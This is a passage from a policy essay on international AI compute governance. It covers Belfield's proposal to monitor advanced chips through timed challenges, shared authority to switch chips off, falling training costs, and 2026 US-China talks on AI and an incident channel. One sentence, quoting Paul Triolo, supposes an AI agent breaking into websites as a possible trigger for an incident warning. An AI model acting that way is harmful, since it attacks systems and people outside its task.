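Belfield replies that controls need cover only the most advanced AI chips. He and his colleagues estimated that these make up less than 1% of high-end chips and less than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the controls would not affect phones and laptops. He also describes a way to monitor chips that reveals whether they are in use but not what they compute. An auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply suggests that a chip may be busy with an unannounced training run. He adds that American export controls already affect the whole world and have support from both parties. A chip agreement would at least give countries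 shut out by those controls a way to regain access.

The small number of chips is only partly reassuring, because frontier AI depends on them. If most hospitals and newspapers used AI, anyone who could switch off those chips would have power over these institutions. This would be true even if officials read no private data, since an official can refuse to renew a chip's permit without knowing what the chip does. Monitoring that shows only whether a chip is busy can't distinguish medical research from a cyberattack, so it is better suited to finding secret training runs than to stopping the misuse of finished models.

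How intrusive the regime becomes depends largely on whether it covers only the newest models or every model above a fixed level of danger. Belfield intends his threshold to rise over time so that it always covers just a few frontier systems. But a model that is dangerous today will still be dangerous when many more people can afford to train it. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues assume, better methods and cheaper chips cut the cost of training a given model by a factor of about 3.9 each year, so a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $108,000 in five years. A government that wanted to prevent anyone from training such a model would have to monitor far more people than Belfield proposes.

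Several countries could share the authority to switch off chips. The main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and a rule could require three of those five countries to agree before anyone's permit lapsed. But Belfield observes that America's East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China. If Taiwan, Japan and South Korea usually voted with the United States, there would be roughly two independent votes instead of five.

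### What exists in late 2026

Under existing international arrangements, countries share information and testing but don't gain control over one another's AI. In 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of government institutes that test AI. British and American testers have since examined Kimi K3 together, but neither country gained a veto over the other's models.

The United States and China agreed to begin a dialogue on AI when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Treasury Secretary Bessent said one aim was to keep AI models away from "non-state actors". Such cooperation might prevent terrorism, but it would not restrain either government's own use of AI.

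At their meeting in Washington in September, the US and Chinese presidents also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House did not say which incidents would justify using it, what information each side would share or when it would open, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the Chinese government wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

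The plans were slightly more specific by 10 November, when Bessent gave a speech in New York. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". That wording, like similar wording in American legislation, would not restrain a leader who directed the AI personally. Bessent said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen that month, would advance the dialogue, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

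Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to notify each other of incidents, but not to cooperate on technology or govern AI comprehensively. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might trigger a warning. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.
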